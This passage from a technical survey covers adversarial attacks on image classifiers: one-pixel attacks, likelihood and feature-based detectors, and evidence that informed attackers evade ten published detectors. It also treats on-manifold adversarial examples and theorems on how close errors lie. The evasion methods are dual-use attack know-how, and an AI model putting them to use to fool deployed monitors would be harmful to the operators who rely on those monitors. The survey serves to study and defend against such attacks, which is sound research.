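bits more than a perfect guess. If the model had predicted the original colours perfectly and the attack moved each by 133 levels, the average for Network in Network, the altered pixel would cost about 280 extra bits in a smooth area with $b = 2$, but only 23 in a busy one with $b = 20$. These are rough figures. A mixture usually includes a wide curve that limits the cost of surprises, while the altered pixel also spoils the predictions for some of its neighbours.

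Glow needed about 10,600 bits for an average CIFAR-10 test image, 240 more than for an average training image. The house numbers differed from the test images by 3,300 bits. An extra 23 bits would be undetectable amid variation this large. Even an extra 280 bits might not trigger an alarm, because a smooth image starts with such a high likelihood that it could still score as more probable than an ordinary busy photograph.

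Small changes spread over the whole image have the opposite effect. In *Autoregressive Generative Modeling with Noise Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2022), changing values by a single level, which people can hardly see, drastically lowered the likelihood under standard models. If such a change added only a tenth of a bit per value, the total would rise by 307 bits, more than the altered pixel adds in a smooth area. A detector for one-pixel attacks should therefore use the score of the worst-predicted pixel instead of the total. This would be a learned version of the largest local residual discussed in "How far a one-pixel change moves the input distribution". Nobody seems to have measured the likelihood of one-pixel adversarial examples, so these estimates are untested.

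Density models also fail against attackers who account for them. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) confirmed that PGD images have much lower PixelCNN likelihoods than natural ones when the attacker ignores the detector. But an attacker with access to the density model obtained misclassified images with higher likelihoods than the originals.

### How typical the internal features are

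Kirichenko and colleagues found that flows recognised unfamiliar data better when they learned from a network's high-level features instead of from pixels. Many out-of-distribution detectors use such features. A detector that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2018 fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class. It then measures how far a new image lies from the nearest class centre $\mu_c$, using the Mahalanobis distance:

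$$M(x) = \min_c \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of features and $\Sigma$ is their covariance matrix, so the distance is measured in standard deviations. Suppose there is only one feature, centred at 0 for cats and 10 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 2 for both. An altered cat image with a feature of 5.5 is classified as a dog but lies 2.25 standard deviations from the centre of the dogs, so a cut-off of 2 would catch it. If the attack moved the feature to 7, the distance would be 1.5 and the detector would accept the image as an ordinary dog.

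Local intrinsic dimensionality measures how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. If an image's features have 10 neighbours within some radius and 40 within twice that radius, the data around it behave like a two-dimensional surface, since doubling the radius of a disc quadruples its area. If the count rises from 10 to 320, the local dimension is five. Detectors that use this measure assume that altered images leave the surface on which clean data gather, so their neighbours lie in more directions. A one-pixel attack that moves the features into the middle of the wrong class would evade detection by this score too.

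Carlini and Wagner found evidence that adversarial examples can score as typical even when the attack was not designed to evade the detector. They tested a detector that estimates how densely training images of the predicted class surround a new image in feature space. On CIFAR-10, 80 per cent of adversarial examples scored as more typical than the images they came from. The attack changes all pixels slightly, so one-pixel attacks may behave differently.

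Other detectors work with the logits. The simplest uses the largest softmax probability, and a related one uses the energy score, $\log \sum_i e^{Z(x)_i}$. For both, a low value suggests unfamiliar data, but they can give opposite results for the same attack. In the cat-and-dog example from the first section, the attack lowers the largest probability from 0.50 to 0.44, which makes the image look slightly more suspicious. But it raises the energy score from 3.70 to 3.92, which makes the misclassified image look more familiar than the original. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on landing aircraft with cameras, includes the energy score among its references, along with nearest-neighbour distances and ReAct, a method that caps unusually large features before computing a score.

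### Answers before and after a filter

A detector can also filter the image and check whether the classifier's answer changes. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) introduced the best-known method, which reduces the number of colour levels and smooths the image with a median filter. It triggers an alarm if the total change in the classifier's probabilities is large. For example, if the classifier gives "dog" 0.55 and "cat" 0.40 before filtering, and "dog" 0.10 and "cat" 0.85 afterwards, the total change is 0.90 out of a possible 2.

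Median filters work particularly well against one-pixel attacks because they remove a lone outlier almost completely. Averaging over a 3-by-3 pixel window would instead spread a change of 133 levels over nine pixels, at about 15 levels each, and the classifier might still respond to it.

Song and colleagues measured how well squeezing restores the right answer, but not how well it detects attacks. On CIFAR-10, a classifier with squeezing correctly classified 78 per cent of Carlini-Wagner images and 75 per cent of DeepFool images. Against the iterative attack, it correctly classified 13 per cent when values could change by 2 levels, and none at 8 levels. If an image is still misclassified after squeezing, the classifier's answers before and after may well agree, and the detector would then not flag the image.

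Filtering also lowers accuracy on clean images. Squeezing reduced it from 92 to 84 per cent. If both figures come from the same network, at least 8 per cent of clean images went from a right answer to a wrong one, so a detector that flagged every changed answer would raise false alarms on at least that share of clean images. Flagging only changes in probability above a cut-off can reduce this rate, but would also miss some attacks. "Filters, pixel repair and training against sparse changes" covers detectors built specifically for one-pixel changes.

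### Ten detectors and three kinds of attacker

The best evidence on how these methods perform under attack comes from Carlini and Wagner's 2017 tests of ten detectors. The following results are for a Carlini-Wagner attack by someone who does not know a detector exists.

| What the detector does | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Adds an "adversarial" class to the classifier | 98.5% detected | 70% detected, 40% false alarms |
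| Trains a separate network on the pixels | 98% detected | 70% detected, 40% false alarms |
| Trains a separate network on inner layers | not tested | 81% detected, 28% false alarms |
| Tests principal components of inner layers | 62% detected, 37% false alarms | 56% detected, 40% false alarms |
| Tests principal components of the pixels | detects the attack | finds no difference |
| Estimates density in feature space | detects the attack | fails |
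| Switches off random parts of the network | 75% detected | 95% detected |

The other three are the MMD batch test covered in the previous section, a filter that averages each pixel with its neighbours, and a classifier that uses only an image's main principal components. The averaging filter undid 80 per cent of the attacks that had changed the answer by only a narrow margin.

A detection rate means little without the false-alarm rate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images are adversarial, and a detector catches 81 per cent of them but also flags 28 per cent of the clean images. It raises 81 correct alarms and 2,772 false ones, so fewer than 3 in 100 alarms are correct. Carlini and Wagner recommend reporting the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

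A detector can also succeed on MNIST simply because the edges of the images are almost always black and ordinary attacks make some of these pixels slightly brighter. This explained why the detector based on principal components of the pixels worked on MNIST but failed on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border. A one-pixel change on an MNIST border would be just as easy to notice, but detecting it would not show that the detector works on photographs.

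Some detectors did much better against older attacks. The two methods at the top of the table detected FGSM and JSMA with nearly 100 per cent accuracy, and the network on inner layers detected them 99 per cent of the time. JSMA is a sparse attack that alters pixels one after another, choosing those that do most to move the answer towards the attacker's class, until the answer changes or it reaches a limit. So detectors can catch at least one sparse attack when the attacker is unaware of them. Carlini and Wagner excluded JSMA from their main tests because it was weaker than their own attack, and they did not test changes to a single pixel.

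All ten methods failed once the attacker knew the detector and its parameters. Five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner measured protection by how much a detector increased the L2 distance an attacker had to move an image. Adding an "adversarial" class increased this distance on MNIST by only 10 per cent, from 2.05 to 2.26, and the attack succeeded every time. The detector network that reads the classifier's inner layers increased the distance on CIFAR-10 from 0.169 to 0.227, but people still could not see the change to the image.

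Keeping the parameters secret did not help much. Carlini and Wagner trained the classifier with the added class on half of the training data and gave the attacker the other half to train a copy. Images made to fool the copy also fooled the defended classifier 98 per cent of the time. They needed only 4 per cent more distortion than in the same experiment without a defence.

The most resistant detector classifies an image about 30 times, with different random parts of the network switched off, and raises an alarm if the answers vary. It caught 60 per cent of the images in Carlini and Wagner's first attack, and would have looked fairly robust if they had stopped there. A better-designed attack then evaded it 98 per cent of the time. They report that this required about five times as much distortion on CIFAR-10, but the change remained invisible.

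Song and colleagues used this kind of evidence to support a related defence, which moves each image towards a more probable one before classifying it. They spent about 10 hours producing 100 attack images, none of which fooled the combined system, and concluded that images that fool it are hard to find in general. They also argued that the density model and the classifier are separate networks, so a change that fools one is unlikely to fool the other. The later attack on PixelCNN as a detector weakens the second argument, because it fooled both networks at once.

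An attacker limited to one pixel has far less freedom than the attackers in these experiments. Earlier calculations suggested that for about half of the noisy images attacked on AllConv, roughly 120 million of the 17 billion possible alterations change the answer. A detector that catches 99.9 per cent of these would still miss about 120,000, which an informed attacker could use. But on an image with only 100 successful alterations, the same detector would probably catch them all. Single-input detectors could therefore be more useful against informed one-pixel attacks than the ten-detector study suggests, especially for images that are already hard to attack. An adaptive one-pixel attack on these detectors would test this.

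According to Zhou and colleagues (2026), more recent detectors still have the basic problem. They write that single-input detectors typically learn to recognise attacks on a particular classifier or of a particular type, and so may fail against new attacks. One method avoids this dependence by using diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, but adaptive attacks based on diffusion models can defeat it. Zhou and colleagues have a reason to stress these weaknesses, since they propose a batch test as the alternative.

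### Predicting errors instead of recognising unfamiliar data

Most of these detectors look for unusual inputs, on the assumption that a classifier fails on data unlike its training set. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that a monitor should instead predict when the model is wrong. If $\Omega(x)$ is the correct answer and $C(x)$ the classifier's, a perfect monitor raises an alarm exactly when

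$$C(x) \neq \Omega(x).$$

They call such inputs "out of model scope". Whether an input belongs to this group depends on the classifier, while researchers usually decide whether data are out of distribution without considering any model.

Guérin and colleagues argue, among other things, that nobody has a clear definition of "out of distribution". When they brightened CIFAR-10 images in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7 to 80.4, 55.2 and 37.9 per cent, with no obvious step at which the images stopped belonging to the distribution. They raise the same difficulty for an attack that causes a few extra errors by changing random pixels. They consider defining a set of images as out of distribution if the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. One-pixel attacks on every image would reduce Network in Network's accuracy from 87.7 to about 57 per cent, so the altered set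 would be out of distribution under a limit of 80 per cent. But this definition applies to sets and cannot classify a single image.

They also argue that unfamiliar inputs and errors overlap only partly, so a detector of unfamiliar data discards some correct answers and accepts some wrong ones.

To measure the difference, Guérin and colleagues paired each of three image collections with nine added sets: three with new classes, three with blur, pixelation or changed brightness, and three with adversarial attacks. With two types of network, this made 54 scenarios. They first simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which raises an alarm on every image from the added set and on none from the ordinary test set. They calculated its recall, the share of the classifier's errors that it caught, and its precision, the share of its alarms that were for images the classifier got wrong.

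Even this perfect detector missed errors. Its median recall was below 0.93 for new classes and lower for the other two kinds of shift. Its precision was 1 for new classes, because a classifier cannot correctly label an input whose class it was not trained on, but considerably lower for the other two kinds.

Recall depends on the mix of images. A classifier with 93.7 per cent accuracy makes 630 errors on 10,000 ordinary images. If the test also includes 10,000 images of unknown classes, the perfect detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, a recall of 0.94. With only 100 such images, it catches 100 of 730, a recall of 0.14. Unfamiliar inputs are often rare in deployment, so the argument may be stronger there than on the benchmark.

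To do the same calculation for one-pixel attacks, suppose that a detector flags every image with an altered pixel and no others, and that an attacker alters 10,000 of 20,000 images sent to Network in Network. At the accuracy and attack success rate that Su and colleagues report, the classifier would misclassify about 4,320 of the altered images and 1,230 of the others, assuming that the attack does not correct any existing mistakes. The detector's recall for errors would be 0.78, but its precision would be only 0.43, because the classifier would still get more than half of the flagged images right.

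A real attacker would probably send only the images that worked. Every alarm from a perfect attack detector would then concern a wrong answer, so its precision would be 1. This limits Guérin and colleagues' argument when security is the concern. An operator needs to know that someone is attacking the system, for example to block the sender, and a monitor that treats attacks and ordinary mistakes alike does not provide that information. It makes sense to judge a monitor by the errors it prevents and to report separately how many attacks it catches.

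The choice of criterion also affected how real detectors compared. Guérin and colleagues tested six: Mahalanobis distance, the largest softmax probability, the energy score, ReAct combined with each of those two scores, and Outside-the-Box, which raises an alarm when features fall outside the range seen in training. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall when the task was to detect the classifier's errors, but it did not stand out when the task was to recognise unfamiliar data. The benefit of ReAct was also clearer when the task was to detect errors. A ranking based on unfamiliar data is therefore a poor guide to which detector will catch the most errors.

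They also slightly improved a monitor by removing misclassified images from its training data. A ResNet-34 classifier misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images, and a monitor that learns from all 50,000 treats those 127 as examples of safe inputs. Removing such images raised the average recall of a simple version of Outside-the-Box from 0.75 to 0.77. Average precision still rounded to 0.68, although a statistical test detected a slight decline.

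These benchmark results are optimistic in two ways. First, for the five detectors that need a cut-off, Guérin and colleagues chose the cut-off with the best balance of precision and recall, which an operator cannot do without knowing the future errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same error criterion and studies how to choose the cut-off. Second, the adversarial images came from FGSM, DeepFool and PGD with standard settings, and none of these attacks targeted the monitors. The error criterion measures harm better, but the test still needs an attacker who knows the monitor.

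## Misclassified images made to lie inside the data distribution

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can't distinguish a misclassified image that is as ordinary as the images the classifier gets right. Since 2017 several groups have tried to produce such images deliberately. There are three reasons to doubt their results. The images may not match the data distribution, they may no longer belong to their original class, or the search may only have found mistakes that the classifier already makes on ordinary test images.

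### Searching a generator's inputs

An attack that changes pixels can easily push an image outside the data distribution, because most combinations of pixel values look nothing like a photograph. A handwritten digit from MNIST has 784 pixels, but a few properties, such as slant and stroke thickness, account for much of the difference between one "5" and another. Researchers therefore picture natural images as a low-dimensional surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible images.

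A generative model learns to approximate this surface. It converts a short list of random numbers $z$, called the latent code, into an image $G(z)$. Changing $z$ instead of the pixels can make a stroke thicker or thinner, but a good generator should not produce a stray white dot, because its training images rarely or never contained one.

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, searched the codes of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to make images that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Their MNIST generator takes 64 latent numbers. They also trained an inverter $I$, which estimates the code of an existing image, and defined a natural adversarial example as

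$$x^* = G(z^*), \qquad z^* = \arg\min_{z} \|z - I(x)\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(G(z)) \neq f(x),$$

where $f$ is the classifier's answer. The search draws random codes near $I(x)$ and widens the radius until one of the resulting images changes the answer. It needs no gradients, so it also works on a random forest, a classifier made of decision trees.

Because the search continues until it succeeds, Zhao and colleagues report how far the code had to move rather than a success rate. Over 100 test digits, the average distance was 1.24 for a random forest with 90.45 per cent accuracy and 1.61 for LeNet with 98.71 per cent. Across 80 classifiers, the more accurate ones generally required larger changes.

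In a pilot study with 20 digits and 13 responses per question, people said that the altered images looked handwritten 88 per cent of the time when the images were made to fool a random forest, and 71 per cent when they were made to fool LeNet. People also judged which of two altered images was closer to the original, but they were not asked which digit an image showed. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small changes do not alter the class.

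That assumption looks doubtful in their other image experiment, which used a classifier that separates churches from towers. To change its answer from "church" to "tower", the search sharpened roofs, narrowed buildings or turned a tree into a tower. Many people would also call that last picture a tower, in which case the classifier is right. The classifier was also only 71.3 per cent accurate on ordinary photographs. The basic version of the search draws 5,000 codes in every round, and even LeNet would make about 65 errors on that many ordinary test digits.

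### New images with human labels

In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) made adversarial images without starting from existing ones. (Song had also led the work on *PixelDefend*.) They call an image an unrestricted adversarial example if people recognise it and the classifier gets it wrong, whether or not it resembles any particular photograph.

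Their generator takes the intended class $y$ as a second input. To find an image that shows $y$ but that the classifier assigns to another class $t$, the search minimises

$$-\log f(t \mid G(z,y)) + \frac{\lambda_1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\bigl(|z_i - z_i^0| - \varepsilon,\, 0\bigr) - \lambda_2 \log c(y \mid G(z,y)).$$

Here $f(t \mid \cdot)$ is the classifier's probability for $t$, and $m$ is the length of the code. The first term favours the wrong answer. The middle term keeps the code near a random starting point $z^0$, so that the search doesn't return the same picture every time. The last term favours images that a separate classifier $c$ assigns to the intended class. *AT-GAN* (2019) argues that agreement from $c$ doesn't guarantee that an image looks realistic to people, so the method needs human evaluation.

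Song and colleagues had five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, label each image or mark it as belonging to no class, and took the majority vote. On real MNIST digits, the vote matched the official label 99.6 per cent of the time.

They attacked classifiers that had already learned from adversarial examples during training, a standard defence.

| Data | PGD attack | Latent search, label confirmed by people |
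|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10.4% | 85.2% |
| SVHN house numbers | 59.9% | 84.2% |
| CelebA faces, female or male | 20.5% | 91.1% |

The columns are not directly comparable, because PGD could make only small changes to existing images and could aim for any wrong class. The 85.2 per cent in the last column is the share of images that kept their intended label, not the share that fooled the classifier. The search restarted from new random codes until the classifier gave the wrong answer, so every image the workers saw had already fooled it.

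Images from some classes lost their label much more often than others. Song and colleagues also attacked two MNIST classifiers that come with certificates, which are proofs that no sufficiently small change to a given image can alter the classifier's answer. Overall, 86.6 and 88.8 per cent of the generated images kept their label, but only 48.3 and 57.3 per cent of those meant to show the digit 1 did. The attack does not break the certificates, because it generates new images and the certificates cover only small changes to existing ones.

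The generated digits also did not fully match the data distribution. Workers shown a generated digit next to a real one correctly picked out the generated one 76.8 per cent of the time for one certified classifier and 78.2 per cent for the other, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Even an ideal observer could reach 76.8 per cent only if the total variation distance between the generated and real digits were at least 0.32. A perfect density monitor could therefore have detected a difference. Song and colleagues attribute the errors to covariate shift, a change in the input distribution.

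Song and colleagues gave the MNIST images with confirmed labels to five other classifiers, which recognised between 77.1 and 95.1 per cent of them. This suggests the search had mostly found weaknesses of one network, rather than badly written digits that any classifier would get wrong.

A second classifier could therefore serve as a monitor. An ordinary ResNet correctly classified 92.7 per cent of these images, so it disagreed with the attacked network on at least that many. On clean digits, where the two networks are 99.3 and 98.4 per cent accurate, they can disagree on at most 2.3 per cent. An attacker who knew about the second network could search for images that fool both.

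### On-manifold errors and generalisation

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, made label survival part of the definition. An altered image $\tilde x$ with original label $y$ counts as an on-manifold adversarial example only if

$$f(\tilde x) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad p(y \mid \tilde x) > p(y' \mid \tilde x) \ \text{ for every other class } y'.$$

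If someone bends a "5" until it is more likely to be a "6", a classifier that answers "6" has made no mistake.

Testing this definition requires knowing the data distribution, so Stutz and colleagues created a dataset called FONTS by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces. Because they wrote the program that draws the letters, they know the manifold exactly. For EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CelebA, they had to learn the manifold by training one generator per class.

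Stutz and colleagues first checked where ordinary pixel attacks end up. On FONTS, the closest genuine letter to a PGD image was almost always the original one, and the distance between them was almost equal to the size of the perturbation, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They explain that if a well-trained classifier's loss is nearly constant along the manifold, the gradient of the loss has almost no component in that direction, and an attack that follows the gradient moves straight off the manifold.

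They then kept the attack on the manifold by changing the latent code:

$$\max_{\zeta}\; L\bigl(f(G(z+\zeta)),\, y\bigr) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\zeta\|_\infty \le \eta,$$

usually with $\eta = 0.3$. This also produced misclassified images, although they were much harder to find than off-manifold ones. Stutz and colleagues plot the success rate against test error instead of giving one figure per dataset, because it depends strongly on how much training data the classifier had. As the training set grew from 250 to 40,000 images, test error and on-manifold success fell together. The success of ordinary pixel attacks hardly changed. From this they conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially the same thing as generalisation, the ability to classify new images from the same source.

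The evidence is strongest on FONTS, where the images certainly belong to the distribution. The link was weaker on Fashion-MNIST. On CelebA, Stutz and colleagues concede that most of the altered faces were not very realistic.

No one checked the labels. They depend on each class having its own generator, so that the generator for "5" produces only fives. When Stutz and colleagues used one generator for all classes, some images crossed into another class even with $\eta$ reduced to 0.1. Training on on-manifold examples clearly improved accuracy on FONTS, particularly when training images were scarce, but slightly reduced it when the examples came from the shared generator, because some of them were mislabelled.

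### Scenes with a known distribution

In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) extended the idea of a known distribution to three-dimensional objects. They rendered about half a million images of objects from 11 categories. Ten numbers describe the camera, including its position, direction and field of view, and eleven describe each of up to four lights. They drew all these numbers at random from ranges they chose.

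Nobody can verify that a particular image from a learned generator belongs to the data distribution. Likelihood scores don't solve this, because density models can assign higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to the animal images they were trained on. A rendered image belongs to the distribution if its camera and light settings lie within the chosen ranges, which is simple to check.

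The search starts from a correctly classified image. In each round, it picks random settings near the current ones, renders images with them, and moves towards the settings that lower the classifier's confidence in the correct class. It stops when the classifier first misclassifies an image, or after 15 rounds.

| Network | Test accuracy | Error found by moving the camera | Error found by changing the lights |
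|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 40% |
| Truly Shift Invariant Network | 80% | 53% | 25% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 36% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 42% |
| DeiT transformer, distilled | 64% | 86% | 55% |
| DeiT transformer | 63% | 85% | 51% |
| Vision transformer | 58% | 85% | 65% |

For ResNet18, the average change was 1.83 per cent of the range for the camera and 6.52 per cent for the lights. Each rate comes from ten repeats with 20 starting images. Even if all 200 images were different, the sampling error on the 71 per cent figure would be about 6 percentage points either way.

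The label depends only on the object, since a chair remains a chair from any angle. A person might not recognise the object in some of the random views, such as those from below or upside down. But the changes are small, so it is unlikely that many objects became unrecognisable between the starting image and the misclassified one. The printed algorithm has no step that keeps the search within the training ranges, although Madan and colleagues say it stays within them.

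The low test accuracies matter more. ResNet18 misclassifies a quarter of random views, so if errors were independent, five new views of an object would include at least one error about 76 per cent of the time. Finding a misclassified view is therefore unremarkable, and the interesting result is how close that view is to the starting image. Across the seven networks, error rates for camera changes also correlate almost perfectly with test accuracy, which supports Stutz and colleagues' conclusion.

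But high accuracy alone does not rule out nearby errors. Madan and colleagues also trained small networks to tell apart points drawn from two boxes, one with coordinates between −10 and 10 and the other between 20 and 40. Networks with over 99 per cent accuracy still had an error near almost every test point until the training set became very large. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions increased the number of training points needed almost a hundredfold, and in 500 dimensions even 10 million were not enough.

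Madan and colleagues attribute this to geometry, since in many dimensions most points lie close to a class boundary. In a 500-dimensional box, for example, more than 99 per cent of random points lie within half a per cent of the box's width from a face, compared with 18 per cent in 20 dimensions. A network that draws the boundary slightly wrong can have errors close to nearly every point, even though those errors take up very little of the box. "What has been proved about errors and their detection" covers theorems on this effect.

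Test error therefore measures how often a random input is misclassified, while attack success measures how often an ordinary input has a misclassified one nearby. More training data can reduce both, but adding the errors that a search finds may not help. When Madan and colleagues added 20,000 such errors to 100,000 training points in 100 dimensions, the search still succeeded every time. Similar training had improved accuracy on FONTS, which has a far simpler manifold.

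An attacker who can choose the view makes these errors much more frequent. At the measured rates, small camera changes would reduce ResNet18's accuracy from 75 to about 22 per cent. It makes little difference to the victim whether the images are "attacks" or "test errors". The remedy is a better classifier, because a density monitor has no basis for flagging any of these images individually.

Madan and colleagues also changed the viewpoint of ImageNet photographs, using a model that predicts how a scene looks from a slightly different position. They found that ResNet18 and CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text, misclassified some of the resulting images. They describe these images as only approximately in-distribution, because the view-predicting model may introduce other changes.

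### Guided diffusion models

Diffusion models have since replaced GANs in much of this work because they produce better images. *ScoreAdv* (2025) uses the classifier's gradient to steer each denoising step towards a chosen wrong class, and *VENOM* (2025) adds text prompts. *NatADiff* (2025) uses diffusion to generate what it calls natural adversarial examples. *Adversarially Guided Diffusion for LiDAR Range Image Synthesis* (2026) applies the approach to range images from laser scanners. Its definition of an unrestricted adversarial example requires the example to stay on the manifold of benign data.

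A definition cannot establish that the generated images meet it. Better generators reduce the problem of realism, but guidance creates another. If a perfect generator draws images with probability $p(x)$, steering it towards class $t$ makes it favour images for which the classifier's probability $f(t \mid x)$ is high, roughly in proportion to

$$p(x)\, f(t \mid x)^w,$$

where $w$ is the strength of the guidance. For an accurate classifier, most images with a high probability for "dog" really do show dogs. A prompt or class input that asks for a cat pulls the other way, and the result may be a misclassified cat, a dog, or something between the two. High image quality is therefore no substitute for human labels.

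Guidance also changes the distribution of the batch. Even if every image is plausible, too many may lie near the boundary between cats and dogs, and a batch test on internal features could detect the excess.

### Comparison with one-pixel images

Changing one of 1,024 pixels rarely turns a cat into a dog, so there is strong evidence that a one-pixel image keeps its original label, but only weak evidence that it belongs to the data distribution. If the generator is good, latent search produces plausible images, but their labels need checking.

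If one-pixel attacks leave the manifold at a right angle, as PGD did on FONTS, the altered image is about as far from the nearest natural image as it is from its original. That distance is a small fraction of the typical distance between photographs. Stutz and colleagues point out that any change to a background pixel that is constant throughout EMNIST, however small, produces an image with zero probability under the data distribution. A stray dot in a CIFAR-10 photograph is only improbable, but a monitor that compares neighbouring pixels could still detect it.

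A small camera movement can change many pixels at once and still leave nothing for that monitor to detect. If an attacker always widened the field of view by 1.83 per cent of its range, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap for that setting would be about 0.018. Even a monitor with access to the true scene settings would need around 11,000 scenes per sample to detect that gap with an uncorrected test.

A batch of such images still differs from ordinary traffic. Small camera changes would raise ResNet18's error rate by about 53 percentage points, so the total variation distance between the attacked and ordinary images is at least 0.53. The corresponding lower bound for one-pixel attacks on Network in Network is 0.31. A monitor would have to recognise the scenes that the classifier gets wrong to use this difference, and Madan and colleagues found no clear pattern in the camera and light settings that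 caused errors.

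## What has been proved about errors and their detection

Madan and colleagues suspected that when data have many dimensions, geometry puts errors close to almost every point. This has been proved for some simple distributions. Other theorems relate detecting altered inputs to classifying them correctly, or describe inputs that no feasible test can distinguish from ordinary ones. All these theorems rely on assumptions that photographs only partly satisfy.

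### Errors near almost every point on a sphere

In *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied the task of classifying points in 500 dimensions by which of two concentric spheres they lie on. The spheres have radii 1 and 1.3, and the points are spread evenly over each. A perfect rule exists, since a point's distance from the centre determines its class.

A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. A version of PGD that stayed on the sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. These errors lie inside the data distribution, but a random sample would almost never contain one.

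The theorem explains why such errors are so close. Let $\mu$ be the share of the inner sphere that a model misclassifies, at most one half, and let $d$ be the average distance from a random point to the nearest error. In $n$ dimensions, for any model at all,

$$d \le O\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For an error rate of 1 per cent, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99)$ is 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the formula gives about 0.10.

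The proof starts from an older result in geometry. Among all error regions of a given size, a cap (the part of the sphere above some height) is the farthest on average from the rest of the sphere. In 500 dimensions, each coordinate of a random point is roughly normal with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045. A cap covering 1 per cent of the sphere therefore begins only 0.10 above the equator, and nearly all points lie within 0.1 or so of the equator. Most points are thus close to the cap, and any other error region of the same size is at least as close on average.

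The distance grows slowly as accuracy improves. Increasing it from 0.10 to 0.21 requires reducing the error rate from one in 100 to about one in 600,000. Gilmer and colleagues compared 60 trained networks of three designs with the formula, and all came close to the largest distance it allows.

"Adversarial Spheres" concludes that, on its dataset, nothing can identify an adversarial example as the result of tampering. This is right in the sense that an altered point on the sphere is exactly as probable as any other. But a monitor can still detect every mistake the network makes by computing each point's distance from the centre, which determines the correct label. The theorem only limits how far away the errors can be, so it does not show that they are hard to recognise.

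Handwritten digits behave differently from points on a sphere, because MNIST images vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others, while a sphere is the same in every direction. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical error region for MNIST that contains 1 per cent of the images but lies at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from them. A convolutional network they trained had an error rate of 0.7 per cent, with errors at an average distance of only 1.3. The geometry of the data therefore allows a classifier with about the same accuracy whose errors are five times as far away.

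### The same argument with pixel counts

A theorem about one-pixel attacks must use L0 distance. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, prove a general result that covers this distance. They call a space concentrated if every region with at least half the probability lies close to almost all the rest. In such a space, if an error region is not too small, adding all points within a certain distance of it produces a region with more than half the probability. Adding points a little farther away then covers nearly all the probability. The proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works.

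One concentrated space consists of images whose pixels are independent of one another, with distance counted in changed pixels. Here a standard inequality, due to McDiarmid, gives the bound directly. Let $D(x)$ be the number of pixels one must change in image $x$ to reach the nearest error, and let $a$ be the average of $D$. Changing one pixel changes $D$ by at most 1. For any such function of $n$ independent pixels, the probability of falling $a$ or more below the average is at most $e^{-2a^2/n}$. Since $D$ is zero exactly on the error region, whose probability is $\mu$,

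$$\mu \le e^{-2a^2/n}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad a \le \sqrt{\frac{n\ln(1/\mu)}{2}}.$$

With 1,024 pixels and an error rate of 1 per cent, $a$ is at most $\sqrt{1024 \times 4.605/2}$, or about 49 pixels. The general theorem then implies that 99 per cent of images lie within 98 pixels of an error, so an attacker would have to change less than a tenth of the pixels in any of those images.

The bound of 49 pixels on the average distance is far above one, and it would fall to one only if the classifier got 99.8 per cent of images wrong. A classifier that gets 1 per cent of images wrong can be almost immune to one-pixel attacks. Suppose every pixel is black or white with equal probability, and a classifier fails exactly when at least 550 of the 1,024 pixels are white. The average image has 512 white pixels, so it is about 38 pixels from an error. Changing one pixel causes a new error only if the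 image already has 549 white pixels, so one-pixel attacks raise the error rate only from about 1.0 to 1.1 per cent.

Real networks are much more vulnerable than the bound requires. Network in Network misclassifies about 12 per cent of CIFAR-10 test images, and the bound for that error rate is 33 pixels. Yet Su and colleagues could change its answer by altering a single pixel on 35 per cent of the images it had classified correctly. The theory can explain why errors are close to correctly classified images in high dimensions, but the success of one-pixel attacks must come from something particular to the networks, such as the sensitive positions that Vargas and Su mapped.

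The bound also fails without independence. Suppose all 1,024 pixels in each image always share the same shade of grey, and a classifier errs only on the darkest 1 per cent of images. Turning any other image into an error means changing every pixel, so the average distance to the nearest error is over 1,000 pixels. Natural photographs lie between this case and independent pixels, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether the space of natural images is concentrated. *It Is All About Data* (2023), a survey of how data affect robustness, describes several later attempts to estimate concentration from real datasets.

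Their definition of an error also differs from the usual one. An altered image counts as an error if the classifier gets that image's correct label wrong, even if the alteration has changed what the correct label is. The difference hardly matters for a single pixel, but changing 49 well-chosen pixels could turn one handwritten digit into another.

*Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) proves that an attacker can find nearby errors in time polynomial in the number of dimensions, provided the coordinates are independent and the error rate is not negligible. This is stronger than proving that nearby errors exist, since they could exist and still be too hard to find.

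### Data that escape these bounds

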